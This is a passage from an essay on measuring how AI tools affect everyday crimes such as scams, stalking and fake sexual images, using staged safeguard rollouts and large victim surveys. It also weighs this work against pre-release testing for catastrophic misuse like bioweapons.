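The subtraction removes whatever raised reports everywhere, such as the kind of publicity that complicates the Grok counts. The estimate would be too low if people in the second half of the markets found a way to use the tool early. A company shouldn't release something it knows to be dangerous to run an experiment, but it could introduce a new safeguard in stages, which would provide the same kind of evidence.

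Victim surveys could fill the largest gap by measuring how often these crimes happen. Victims don't need to recognise AI if the questions cover things they can observe, such as whether a caller sounded like a particular relative, how many messages came in a day, whether anyone made a sexual image of the victim, or whether strangers turned up thinking the victim had invited them. Repeating the same questions every year would make changes visible.

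The samples would have to be big. If 1% of people were stalked in the past year, a survey of 50,000 people would include about 500 victims. If 5% of those victims reported a fake sexual image, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 7%. A survey of this size could detect a large increase from year to year but not a small one. Showing that AI caused the increase would also require other evidence, such as differences in when AI tools became available.

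### Where scarce testing effort should go

There is a serious case for not doing this work. Few people know how to run human uplift studies, and one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described the field as "still kind of small". If a test misses a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, thousands of people could die, and nobody could reverse the mistake. Fraud is painful too, but it is familiar, and banks can block payments, police can warn the public, and a company can tighten a safeguard after the first complaints.

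Financial losses alone can't show whether catastrophic misuse or everyday crime does more harm. A hypothetical disaster that would cause $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year costs an average of $2 billion a year. A 10% rise in the $20.9 billion of losses reported to the FBI for 2025 would cost about the same. But nobody knows the probability of such a disaster or whether AI has raised fraud losses by 10%, and neither figure includes deaths or the fear of being stalked.

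The argument is strongest for the weeks before a company releases a model, when specialists have little time and can reasonably spend it on weapons and hacking. It is much weaker as a reason to measure nothing else. Most of the study designs for everyday crimes don't need biologists or secure laboratories, and many work only after release. Survey statisticians, criminologists and consumer agencies could run these studies without taking anyone away from biosecurity.

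Studying everyday crimes could also improve the tests for catastrophic ones. Biological attacks are so rare that researchers can seldom check whether uplift measured in a laboratory predicts what real attackers would do. Fraud is common enough to allow that check, so if a trial found that AI raised a scam's success rate by half, researchers could look for the same change in victim surveys and bank records. They could then learn how far to trust uplift studies that can't be checked this way.
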